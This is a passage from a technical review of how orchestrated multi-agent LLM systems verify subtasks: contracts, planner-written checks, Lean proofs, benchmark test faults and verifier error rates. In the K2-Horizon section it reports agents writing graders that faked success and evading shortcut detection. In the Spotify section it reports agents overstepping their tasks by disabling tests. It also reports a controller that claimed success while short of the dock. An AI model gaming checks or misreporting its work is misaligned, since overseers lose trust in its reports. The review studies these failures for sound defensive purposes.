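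The results are better evidence about the judge than about the graph. Both judges used the same underlying model and the same rubrics to choose from the same attempts, yet most of the improvement disappeared with the judge that could only read a text version of the files. That supports checking the work itself, whether or not the graph is useful.

A rubric built from the graph could still miss errors. One payroll attempt passed all 29 criteria, but a separate audit found that it had deducted tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%.

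### Calculating what the missing part must do

Sometimes every part of a system is fixed except one. An orchestrator could then calculate the requirement for the missing part instead of writing it by hand. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, do this with an operation called the contract quotient. Let the whole system's contract be to guarantee γ whenever α holds, and let each fixed part i guarantee γᵢ whenever αᵢ holds. The quotient gives the missing part this contract:

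- it may assume α, and that αᵢ ⟹ γᵢ for every fixed part i;
- it must guarantee γ, and that αᵢ holds for every fixed part i.

The missing part can rely on the environment and on the fixed parts meeting their contracts. It must achieve the system's goal without violating the fixed parts' assumptions. Any component that satisfies the quotient completes the system correctly, and no requirement more permissive than the quotient guarantees this.

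Suppose agents A and C are fixed, and the orchestrator wants to delegate B's work.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job | Every scan is legible | The reported total is the sum of all the invoices, each converted at the rate for its date |
| Agent A | Every scan is legible | The table has the right amount, currency and date for each invoice |
| Agent C | Every cell in the euro column is a number | The reported total is the sum of the euro column |

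B may assume that the scans are legible and that A and C meet their contracts. It must guarantee that the reported total is right and that every euro cell is a number. A's assumption adds nothing to what B must guarantee, because the whole job already assumes legible scans. Since C reports the sum of the column, B must produce a column of numbers that adds up to the right total.

The instruction "convert every amount to euros" omits the date and the number format. B might write "€9,200.00" as text, which a person would accept but C's script might skip.

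The quotient is also looser than the requirement most people would write for B. If B makes one invoice €10 too high and another €10 too low, the total is still right and B has met the quotient. That is fine if only the total matters. If the report must also list the largest suppliers, the contract for the whole job has to say so, which makes the quotient stricter. The orchestrator could instead require every row to be correct, which is more than the total needs but easier for B to check.

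The calculation cannot account for an aim that nobody wrote down. If the contract for the whole job specifies only "total spending in euros", a total converted at today's exchange rates satisfies it.

Damera and colleagues tested the method on a simulated warehouse robot that had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. The components that detected people, estimated the robot's position and drove the wheels were fixed, and the controller was the missing part. The fixed components worked as specified only if the controller did not turn the robot too fast. A requirement that describes only the mission omits this limit on turning speed. Testing the controller with perfect stand-ins for the fixed components doesn't reveal the omission, because the stand-ins work however fast the robot turns.

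Of 384 controllers, 12 satisfied the requirement derived from the quotient. All 12 met the system's requirement even when the fixed components performed as badly as their contracts allowed. The mission-only requirement was satisfied by 112 controllers, but 88 of them failed to meet the system's requirement under the same conditions.

Ordinary tests did not expose the danger in one of the 88 unsafe controllers, which completed 30 standard runs of the full simulation without bringing the robot too close to the worker. In a harder setting that the researchers had searched for, it brought the robot closer than the 0.40-metre limit in 6 of 22 runs, once coming within 0.14 metres. Another controller turned too fast before docking, which made the position estimate inaccurate. In all nine runs the robot stopped about 0.26 metres from the dock but reported success.

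The test gives good evidence that an executor needs to know what its neighbours assume, but not that it needs a formal contract. Damera and colleagues also gave the language model a plain-language task that listed the neighbours' limits, and the model again chose a safe controller. In every condition the model chose from the menu because it had failed to write a controller that passed the tests.

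The controller cannot observe everything the quotient refers to, such as the true distance to the worker, so Damera and colleagues gave the controller a stricter requirement based on what it could observe. At least 24 controllers on the menu were safe, but the stricter requirement rejected at least half of them.

One advantage of a calculated requirement over a written one is that it can follow changes in the other parts. In a smaller test with 288 controllers, Damera and colleagues allowed the reports about people to be twice as old. The number of safe controllers fell from 24 to 12, and the quotient admitted exactly those 12. The stricter requirement admitted none, and the mission-only requirement admitted the same 120 as before.

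### Agents that negotiate their contracts

The quotient requires the other contracts to be fixed in advance. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents revise their contracts as they work. The system tries to prove that C programs are free of runtime errors, such as dividing by zero or reading invalid memory. It gives each function its own agent, and only that agent may change the function's contract.

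An agent starts by reading its function and the contracts of the functions that it calls. If one of those contracts does not exist yet, the agent writes a provisional version from the code, so that all the agents can start at once. It then writes a contract for its own function, uses the verification tool Frama-C to check it, and publishes it. Two kinds of message keep the contracts consistent:

- A Supply message tells callers that a function's contract has changed, so that they can recheck their own proofs.
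- A Demand message asks a called function to guarantee more or assume less.

An agent that receives a Demand agrees only if it can prove the new contract. To prove it, the agent may have to send Demands to the functions it calls, or assume more itself and send a Supply message to its callers. In the invoice job, C could demand that B use the rate for each invoice's date, and B could then demand unambiguous dates from A.

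Lin and colleagues prove that the target properties hold if every agent has proved all its obligations and no messages are waiting. This assumes that whoever starts the program meets the preconditions of its entry functions.

VERDICT's largest test was a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. The parser has 210 functions and more than 20,000 lines of code, and experts had needed months to verify it by hand. In about five and a half hours, VERDICT with Claude Opus 4.5 proved all the conditions that rule out runtime errors. PREGUSS, an earlier system that finishes each function before starting on its callers, proved 58.3% of them in about 70 hours.

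Negotiation accounted for much of the quality in programs with long chains of calls. With Opus 4.5, removing Demand messages reduced the share of proved contract conditions from 99.7% to 81% on two smaller parts of the parser. Removing them made almost no difference on four programs with short chains.

About 9% of the contract conditions in the full parser remained unproved, so the soundness result does not cover the whole program. Even a parser without runtime errors can misread a certificate. The agents could settle their disagreements because Frama-C checked each claim, whereas agents that exchange prose summaries have no comparable check on whether a neighbour can keep its promise.

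### Conditions that no single agent can check

Contracts between neighbours work well when each condition concerns one agent's work and what it receives from others. But suppose the orchestrator splits the 200 scans among three copies of agent A. One invoice was scanned twice, and the two scans go to different copies. Each copy returns a table with no duplicates, but the combined table counts the invoice twice. No copy can find the error, because each sees only its own share of the scans.

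Such a condition needs a checker that can see all the results, which here could be the orchestrator once it has joined the tables. Sometimes the orchestrator can replace the joint condition with local ones. If three agents must book a flight, a hotel and a car for at most €2,000 in total, it can allow them €900, €700 and €400. Each agent can then check its own limit, and if all three stay within their limits, the total can't exceed €2,000. The local limits are therefore sound, but they are incomplete because they rule out a €950 flight even when the hotel and car together cost only €800.

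Proving in advance that several agents will always satisfy a joint condition is much harder. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), standard methods can check one agent, modelled as a finite set of states and the moves between them, in time polynomial in the size of the model. For several agents running at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. This is because the agents' state counts multiply, so ten agents with 20 states each can be in about ten trillion joint states.

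It is harder still to determine what a group of agents can achieve no matter what the other agents do. If the agents cannot see one another's states but remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it for every system. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for language models, which do not see one another's reasoning. That may overstate the difficulty, because the result depends on unlimited memory and a real agent can hold only a limited amount of text in its context.

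The review found little work on the problem. The two studies it includes that verify multi-agent systems both treat the whole system as a single machine. Dantas and colleagues list assume-guarantee contracts between agents as a direction for future research. With these contracts, a verifier could examine each agent separately and then compare the contracts, without listing the joint states. Someone would still have to write contracts that cover the joint conditions.

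This much work is needed to prove something about every possible run. To accept one finished job, the orchestrator only has to check what happened in that run. For example, a script can search a 200-row table for duplicates almost instantly. A proof in advance is worth the effort mainly when a violation would be irreversible and no gate could stop it in time.

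## Planners that write the check along with the subtask

People can't write a new set of contracts for every job. VeriMAP has the planner write the checks for each subtask along with the subtask's instruction. The planner is the only agent that sees the whole task, so it is well placed to know what later agents will need from each result.

### How VeriMAP works

For each subtask, the planner names the inputs and outputs and writes a list of checks, each either a short Python program or a criterion in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues instruct the planner to write Python checks that cover a result's structure, its correctness and edge cases such as an empty list. One check on B's table could test that every euro amount is a number, and another could recompute each amount from the exchange rate. For C's summary, the planner might write "the page states which quarter it covers", and a language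 model with the same tools as the executors would decide whether that is true.

The verifier accepts a result only if it passes every check. If a check fails, the executor gets the error message or the model's explanation and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner receives the failed plan with a record of what went wrong, and writes a new one. Work then restarts at the beginning of the new plan. By default, VeriMAP gives up after five rounds of replanning.

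Xu and colleagues illustrate the process with a competition problem, which asks whether some real number x is never a solution of

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

for any real value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and the executor returned both numbers. But at x = −2 the equation becomes 0 = 0, so −2 is a solution for every a, and only 2 is correct. A generic model verifier accepted the wrong answer because both numbers make the denominator zero. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python check that put each candidate back into the original equation. The check rejected −2, and the executor's next attempt was right.

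### What the planner's checks add

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as executor and verifier. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent that does the whole task itself and with two simpler multi-agent systems. One of these systems plans but never verifies, and the other adds a generic verifier, a model that judges each result against the subtask's instruction.

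The five benchmarks cover questions answered from several news articles (MultiHopRAG), short Python functions (HumanEval), harder programming tasks (BigCodeBench-Hard), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved.

| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
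| Single agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Planning alone | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Planning with a generic verifier | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

When the planner split the work but nothing checked it, scores fell below the single agent's on every benchmark. VeriMAP beat the single agent, but only narrowly on the two hardest benchmarks. BigCodeBench-Hard had only 74 test problems, so a lead of four percentage points is three problems. VeriMAP generally cost more than the single agent, by around a tenth of a cent per task.

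The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the value of a check written with knowledge of the whole plan. Both systems plan, verify, retry and replan with the same models, but the generic verifier is given only the subtask's instruction and context. Another difference is that VeriMAP's agents pass each other named fields, while the alternative builds on a system whose agents pass raw text. Having to write checks may also improve the plan. In the competition problem, only VeriMAP's plan passed the original equation to the final step.

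Much of the benefit came from triggering a new plan. On BigCodeBench-Hard, Xu and colleagues report that VeriMAP averaged 1.85 plans per task, compared with 1.07 for the system with the generic verifier, which rarely rejected anything. When they turned replanning off, VeriMAP's score fell from 40.5% to 31.1%, while the other system's stayed at 28.4%.

With other planners, the results were less consistent. When OpenAI's o3 did the planning, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the Olympiads problems, compared with 58.6% for a single o3 agent and 56.9% for the generic verifier. But with Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, against 84.4% for a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent. Part of that gap may come from the executors, which were still GPT-4o-mini. The planner's checks also seem to have lowered the score, because with the same planner and executors, the generic verifier reached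 79.0% and planning alone reached 74.2%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does very well on a task, writing a good plan can be harder than solving it. The kind of check may also matter. In the main experiment, VeriMAP relied almost entirely on natural-language checks for MultiHopRAG. It ran about seven per task, and one wrong rejection is enough to send good work back. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it ran about 14 Python checks per task.

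### When the planner misreads the task

A planner that misreads the task writes the same mistake into its checks, just as a gap in a model's knowledge can carry over into SERA's frozen rubrics. If the planner wrongly tells B to use today's exchange rates, it will also check the euro column against today's rates. B then passes on the first attempt, so the check triggers no retry or replanning.

Training a planner to write better plans, which should reduce such mistakes, had mixed results. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to prefer plans that had led to accepted results over plans that had failed verification. Its score rose from 41.2% to 44.9% on Olympiads but fell from 78.2% to 64.8% on MultiHopRAG.

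An agent that writes its own checks can also make them too easy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes agents that created practice coding tasks and the graders for them. The agents often wrote graders that reported success without running real tests, because this took much less work. The developers added automatic searches for such shortcuts, but agents found ways around them. The developers then also had a model read each grader's code and the record of its run.

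A check on one result cannot detect some failures. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that VeriMAP's checks test outputs, so they would miss an agent working from information that another agent has since changed. For example, agent A might correct an invoice table while agent B is still converting the old version.

### A later test of the same idea

The models in VeriMAP's experiments have all been superseded, and a stronger executor might need fewer checks. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) tests a similar design. Its planner also writes a graph of subtasks with contracts and checks, but the system verifies each agent before using it. A model simulates the new agent on sample inputs and judges whether its outputs would meet the contract. During the job, a second round of checks covers each result before it is passed on.

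When a result fails, Meta-Agent tries to find where the error began. If the executor had good inputs, it tries again. If an earlier agent supplied a bad input, that agent repeats its work before the executor retries. If the contract or the division of tasks is at fault, the planner rebuilds that part of the graph. VeriMAP has no step for rerunning an earlier agent, so it will ask B to retry even when the fault is in A's table.

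With GPT-4o-mini in every role, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7 on six benchmarks. AFlow, which automatically searches for a good workflow, averaged 80.3 and did better on one of the six, the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA (73.5 against 69.5). On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, removing the verification of new agents lowered Meta-Agent's score by 7.1 points, and removing planning lowered it by 3.5.

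This supports the idea that checks matter at least as much as the division of work, but each score comes from a single run and the removal test used only one benchmark. Meta-Agent's average rose to 87.9 when Xu and Tai ran it with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. They did not test that model without the checks, so the rise could be due entirely to the better model.

### Contracts on a fixed set of steps

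A planner that writes new checks for every task can write bad ones. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having developers attach contracts to a fixed library of operations. The system handles requests that need several tool calls. Ordinary code performs some of the operations, and five small language models, each trained for one job, perform the rest. Every operation has an output contract, which might require valid structured data, or require that a name extracted from a text appear in that text.

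The system first splits a request into tasks and puts them in order. Before each task, it looks up the task's prerequisites in a shared record of what it knows so far, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the prerequisite holds, the task goes ahead.
- If the information is missing, the system fetches it and checks again.
- If the prerequisite fails, the system skips the task and reports what would have to change first.

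A tool call runs only when every parameter has a value. If an operation breaks its contract, the system can retry it, use an alternative or stop with an error report. Finally, a general-purpose model receives the record of all these steps and writes the response.

Bhat and colleagues measured what this control adds by removing the contracts, prerequisite checks and recovery steps while keeping the operations. The table gives average scores on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and on BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark.

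| System | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| Forethought without contracts, prerequisite checks or recovery | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| Full Forethought | 77.7 | 82.4 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, splitting the work without these controls was much worse than not splitting it, as with planning alone in the VeriMAP experiment. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it made little difference. Both models gained a lot from the full system. Bhat and colleagues removed all three controls at once, so the test can't show how much each contributes. Most of the scores also come from single runs. The comparison with the model alone is uneven because Forethought includes five specially trained models.

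Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an output can satisfy its contract and still be wrong, and that they have not measured how often this happens. For example, an invoice may show €1,000 before tax and €1,200 after tax, and agent A should record the amount after tax. If it records €1,000 instead, it still satisfies a contract that requires the number to appear on the invoice. The contracts also cover only the recorded steps, and the model that writes the final response can ignore them.

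The fixed library also has drawbacks. Developers worked through 300 scenarios by hand to design the system, which so far handles only tool calls. VeriMAP's planner can at least try to write checks for kinds of tasks nobody prepared for.

### Proofs split into lemmas

In formal mathematics, an orchestrator can check both the parts and the way they fit together. A mathematician often proves a theorem by first proving several smaller results, called lemmas, and then showing that the theorem follows from them. With lemmas L₁ to Lₘ and theorem T, the plan is sound if

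L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₘ ⟹ T

Lean can check this implication before anyone has proved a single lemma. Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, built a system around this ability. It starts from a theorem already written in Lean and proceeds as follows:

1. A model specialised in Lean proofs makes four attempts at the whole theorem.
2. If they all fail, a general-purpose model writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline, with a placeholder where the proof of each lemma should go.
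3. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas, treating the placeholders as finished proofs.
4. The specialised model tries to prove each lemma.
5. If it fails, the general-purpose model judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If not, the system returns to the outline.
6. If the lemma seems sound, the general-purpose model tries a short proof. If that fails too, the system splits the lemma in the same way, up to five levels deep.

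Suppose the theorem is that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd number n. Writing n as 2k + 1 gives n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), so it is enough to prove the lemma that k(k + 1) is even. If the planner leaves this lemma out, Lean rejects the outline. If the planner instead proposes the lemma that k is even, the outline passes, because the theorem would follow from it. But that lemma is false when k is odd, so the system can't prove it and never finishes that proof.

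Formal proof is the most favourable case for planned checks because a planner's mistake can waste effort but can't make Lean accept a false theorem. Lean applies the composition rule exactly, and the executor must supply a proof that Lean can verify. In VeriMAP, by contrast, passing every subtask check doesn't guarantee that the results will complete the whole task.

Hilbert's best combination of models proved 99.2% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and 70.0% of the 660 university-level problems in PutnamBench. The specialised model alone proved about 75% of the miniF2F problems with four attempts. But good checks did not make up for a weak planner. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the general-purpose model, the PutnamBench score fell to 13.3%.

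Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to research mathematics in *Turing Agent*. Their system accepts a split only after Lean verifies that the new claims imply the original one, then assigns independent claims to several agents at once. They used it on manuscripts that an OpenAI model had generated and nobody had yet fully verified in Lean. One result bounds the variation in the length at which a growing random logical formula can no longer be satisfied by any assignment of true and false. Its finished proof has 108 verified auxiliary claims.

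Even with exact checks, delegation does not always help. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) used 423 program specifications to compare a single agent with an orchestrator that dispatches subagents. The orchestrator did about as well for the first 20 model calls per specification, but its success rate then rose more slowly than the single agent's.

### Proving the wrong theorem

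Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original theorem, so Chen and colleagues separately tested Turing Agent's translations of 143 theorems from recent computer science papers. Depending on the model, 97% to 99% of the translations were valid Lean, but only 57% to 62% also preserved the original meaning. Turing Agent reviews the meaning of each statement before returning it, so its reviewer must have missed many of these errors. The final judge was another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so the exact rates are uncertain.

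In one of the manuscripts, the theorem that Turing Agent proved is far from the headline result. The title refers to number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, whereas the theorem covers characteristic zero, where this never happens. Chen and colleagues say so openly, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily be misled.

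The wording of the main theorem matters more than the wording of its lemmas. If a lemma differs from the one in the paper but Lean accepts its proof and the theorem still follows, the theorem is still true. Turing Agent therefore reviews the main statement before proof work starts and keeps it fixed, but reviews lemmas only when their meaning is in doubt. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) likewise stores the original statement as an anchor and separates permission to edit the plan from permission to edit the proof. These measures stop an executor from replacing the theorem with an easier one, but they also preserve any error in the original translation into Lean.

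Some ordinary agent work can use similar checks. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's plan before it runs. One rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after the action "No-Flown" has returned true for the same reservation, and the verifier rejects any plan that could break this rule. If the plan uses a smaller plan, the verifier checks only the smaller plan's contract at that point and verifies its contents separately. As with a theorem, the guarantee covers only what was written down, so a bad plan can still pass if the rule is wrong.

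### Checks that come with the codebase

Checks can also come from outside both the planner and the executor. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that change code across thousands of software components without direct supervision. The surrounding system chooses the verifiers based on the files in each component. For example, it activates the Maven verifier if it finds a configuration file for Maven, a build tool.

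The agent has a single tool for verifying its work and has no information about which checks the tool runs. It can call the tool at any time to get short error messages. The system also runs all the relevant verifiers on a change and submits the change for human review only if they all pass.

Most of these checks predate the agent's task, so they can't reflect a misreading of it. For the same reason, they may not test the new behaviour the task asks for. They are also weak where a component has few tests. Spotify considers changes that pass every test but work incorrectly the most serious kind of failure, because reviewers struggle to spot them among thousands of changes.

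Spotify therefore added a model judge that compares the finished change with the original request. Some agents had been doing more than they were asked to, such as reorganising code or switching off unreliable tests. Across thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter of the changes, and the agents corrected about half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge itself, so nobody knows how many good changes it rejected or how many bad ones it let through.

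## How often verifiers are wrong

Spotify had not measured how often its model judge was wrong, but researchers have measured the error rates of many other verifiers. These rates depend on who wrote the check, who applies it and how thoroughly people have looked for mistakes.

A verifier's "error rate" can mean the share of correct results it rejects, the share of wrong results it accepts, or the share of accepted results that are wrong. The third also depends on the executor, because a weak executor produces more wrong results that the verifier might accept. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies and did not combine their rates, because each rate applies to a particular set of patches and definition of "correct".

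### Tests that experts wrote

In SWE-bench, an agent gets a problem report from an open-source Python project and must write a patch, meaning a change to the code. The tests come from the developers' fix, and the agent never sees them. The patch must make some of them go from failing to passing and keep the others passing.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. One test, for example, required an exact warning message that the problem report never mentioned. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for unfair tests, vague descriptions or other faults.

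The 61.1% is the share of tasks flagged because their tests could reject a valid solution, not the rate at which the tests did so. Three developers labelled each task and OpenAI kept the most severe label, so one developer's concern was enough to flag it. OpenAI thinks the filter probably flagged too many tasks.

The 500 tasks OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, and some of their tests were still too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but the description never gave that name, so a valid fix that used another name would fail. The sample favoured tasks with faulty tests, because a model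 will keep failing those. The faulty tasks they found make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little of the requested feature.

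SWE-bench Verified also has false accepts. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests and reviewed each case where an agent's patch and the developers' patch behaved differently. It found 26 tasks whose original tests accepted wrong patches. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. The program that read the test logs also had bugs, such as treating a comment as a test name. Fixing it exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passing.

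*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively by having a model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, about 20%, and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. On the same patches, the UTBoost tests had exposed errors in only 10 tasks. A count such as 26 faulty tasks is therefore best read as a minimum.

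On 53 tasks, the stronger tests wrongly required details specific to the developers' own patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected those tests before calculating the 20%. Excluding the 53 tasks still gives a rejection rate of about 15%, so the finding does not depend on the corrections.

A project may reject a patch even if it solves the problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they approved only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged.

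Some of the rejected AI patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had falsely accepted them. Others worked but were badly written. The tests had applied their predicate correctly to these patches, but the predicate did not cover the code quality the maintainers wanted. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, and newer models have since overtaken the newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

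*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the researchers' audit of verifiers they had built. Agents had to restore old scientific software that no longer ran, or rebuild engineering and business software from a specification. The researchers found 28 defects in the verifiers, of which 24 caused false rejects and two caused false accepts. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

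Several of the false rejects occurred because the specification prescribed a method that could not reach the accuracy threshold. Another occurred because the reference answer used a scaling factor that the specification never defined. This error was found when three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference. One of the false accepts came from a rule that gave full marks for getting 90% of cases right, so 12 correct circuits out of 13 were enough even though the verifier had proved the other one wrong.

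These are counts of defects, not error rates, and the imbalance may partly reflect how people look for defects. People tend to investigate when a strong model fails an easy task, but they have less reason to check a false accept because it looks like success.

### Verifiers that models wrote

Tasks from ordinary work rarely come with tests, so an orchestrator may ask a model to write them. Veritas, the system from Zhang and colleagues, is an attempt to make such verifiers more reliable. It adds three things to OpenCode, an existing harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent):

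- An evidence header lists what the verifier will receive. If none of that evidence can settle a requirement, the agent must declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.
- A library holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking, which the agent can search for requirements that the task leaves unstated.
- Nine authoring principles cover what to judge, how to compare results and how to deliver a program that runs. They tell the agent, for example, to reject an attempt that does nothing and to accept a correct result in an unexpected form.

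The library helped on an airline task. Claude Code had written a verifier that rejected a correct booking, on the wrong assumption that a basic-economy ticket included no free bags. With the three additions, Claude Code found a rule linking the number of free bags to the customer's membership, and its new verifier accepted the booking.

The principles mattered when the task was to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that each answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and rejected the placeholder.

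To score the generated verifiers, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. Since official verifiers can be wrong too, they first certified the tasks with up to five tests:

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one of its checks, the verdict on at least one attempt changes.
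4. A person investigates every unexpected verdict and decides whether the attempt or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

All five tests ran on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth ran on the two terminal benchmarks. Certification shows that the official verifier handled these attempts properly, but the verifier could still be wrong about others.

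The score is based on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Let pₒ be the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, v the share that the generated verifier passes, and w the share that the official verifier passes. The agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = vw + (1 − v)(1 − w)

and kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose the official verifier passes 20 of 100 attempts. A verifier that fails every attempt agrees with the official one 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0. A verifier that also passes 20 attempts and agrees with the official one on 90 of the 100 has a kappa of about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one, so a harness also loses points when its verifier doesn't run.

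The table gives this score for Veritas and seven other harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. TB-Science is a benchmark of scientific work on the command line.

| Harness | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| OpenCode | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| pi | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Terminus 2 | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
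| Hermes | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Claude Code | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Veritas | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but it beat the best rival by only 0.03 to 0.08. Two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, so chance could explain some of these leads. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, Codex CLI beat Veritas on the three benchmarks where both delivered enough verifiers to compare. The plain harnesses differed from one another by much more than chance could explain, so the same model can write good or nearly useless verifiers depending on the software around it.

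Most mistakes by the verifiers that ran were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected the do-nothing attempt on 97% of tasks and rejected 89% of the incomplete or corrupted results that the official tests also rejected. But they accepted the reference solution on only 45% of tasks. Missing verdicts explain little of this low acceptance rate, since only 7 of the 189 attempts lacked one.

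Giving the model more information could make it too strict. When Zhang and colleagues removed the authoring principles but kept the evidence header and the library, the τ²-bench score fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below plain OpenCode's 0.56. The agent wrote more checks, which rejected more correct work.

In a separate audit, official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake, accepting work they should have rejected. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written checks, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch even with a section missing. Official verifiers probably differ from model-written ones because their writers usually have a reference solution and will notice if the verifier rejects it. A model writing a verifier without a reference solution has to guess which details matter, and each wrong guess can make the verifier reject correct work.

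### Models that apply the check

A model judge can make mistakes even when experts wrote the criteria. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, uses a single judge for all its tasks, and Zhang and colleagues tested that judge on 500 of them. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice at its least random setting. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, a rule that a short script could apply exactly, yet it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

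Agents also check their own work before they hand it over. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Model judges found the point in each trajectory where the agent first had a complete solution, and they recorded what the agent concluded from its later checks. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on the result.

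| Measure | Average across the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent tried to verify | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which it detected an error | 61.43% |
| Error reports that were right | 92.65% |
| Correct solutions that passed its checks | 90.25% |
| Solutions passing its checks that were correct | 51.52% |
| Correctly detected errors that it repaired | 49.36% |

An agent's report of an error is therefore good evidence, but a pass from its own checks is weak evidence. Suppose 30 of an agent's first 100 solutions are correct. At these rates, about 27 of the correct solutions and about 27 of the 70 wrong ones pass, so about half of the passes are false accepts. If 80 were correct instead, about 90% of the passes would be right, even though the agent's checking was no better.

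Self-checking is still worth doing. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. The weakest agent repaired 24% of the errors it correctly detected, while the strongest repaired 76%. Training can improve both checking and repair. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair a smaller model's first solution, then trained the smaller model on those checks and repairs. This raised the success rates of three models by 10 to 17 percentage points.

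Robotics shows a similar trade-off. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared about 150 verifiers for robots and concluded that verdicts tend to become less credible as they require fewer resources and come earlier and more often. The signals that require the fewest resources, such as a model's uncertainty about its next action, describe the model and are only indirect evidence about the task. The paper's conclusion is a judgment drawn from the literature, not a measured error rate.

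### Selection and training make errors worse

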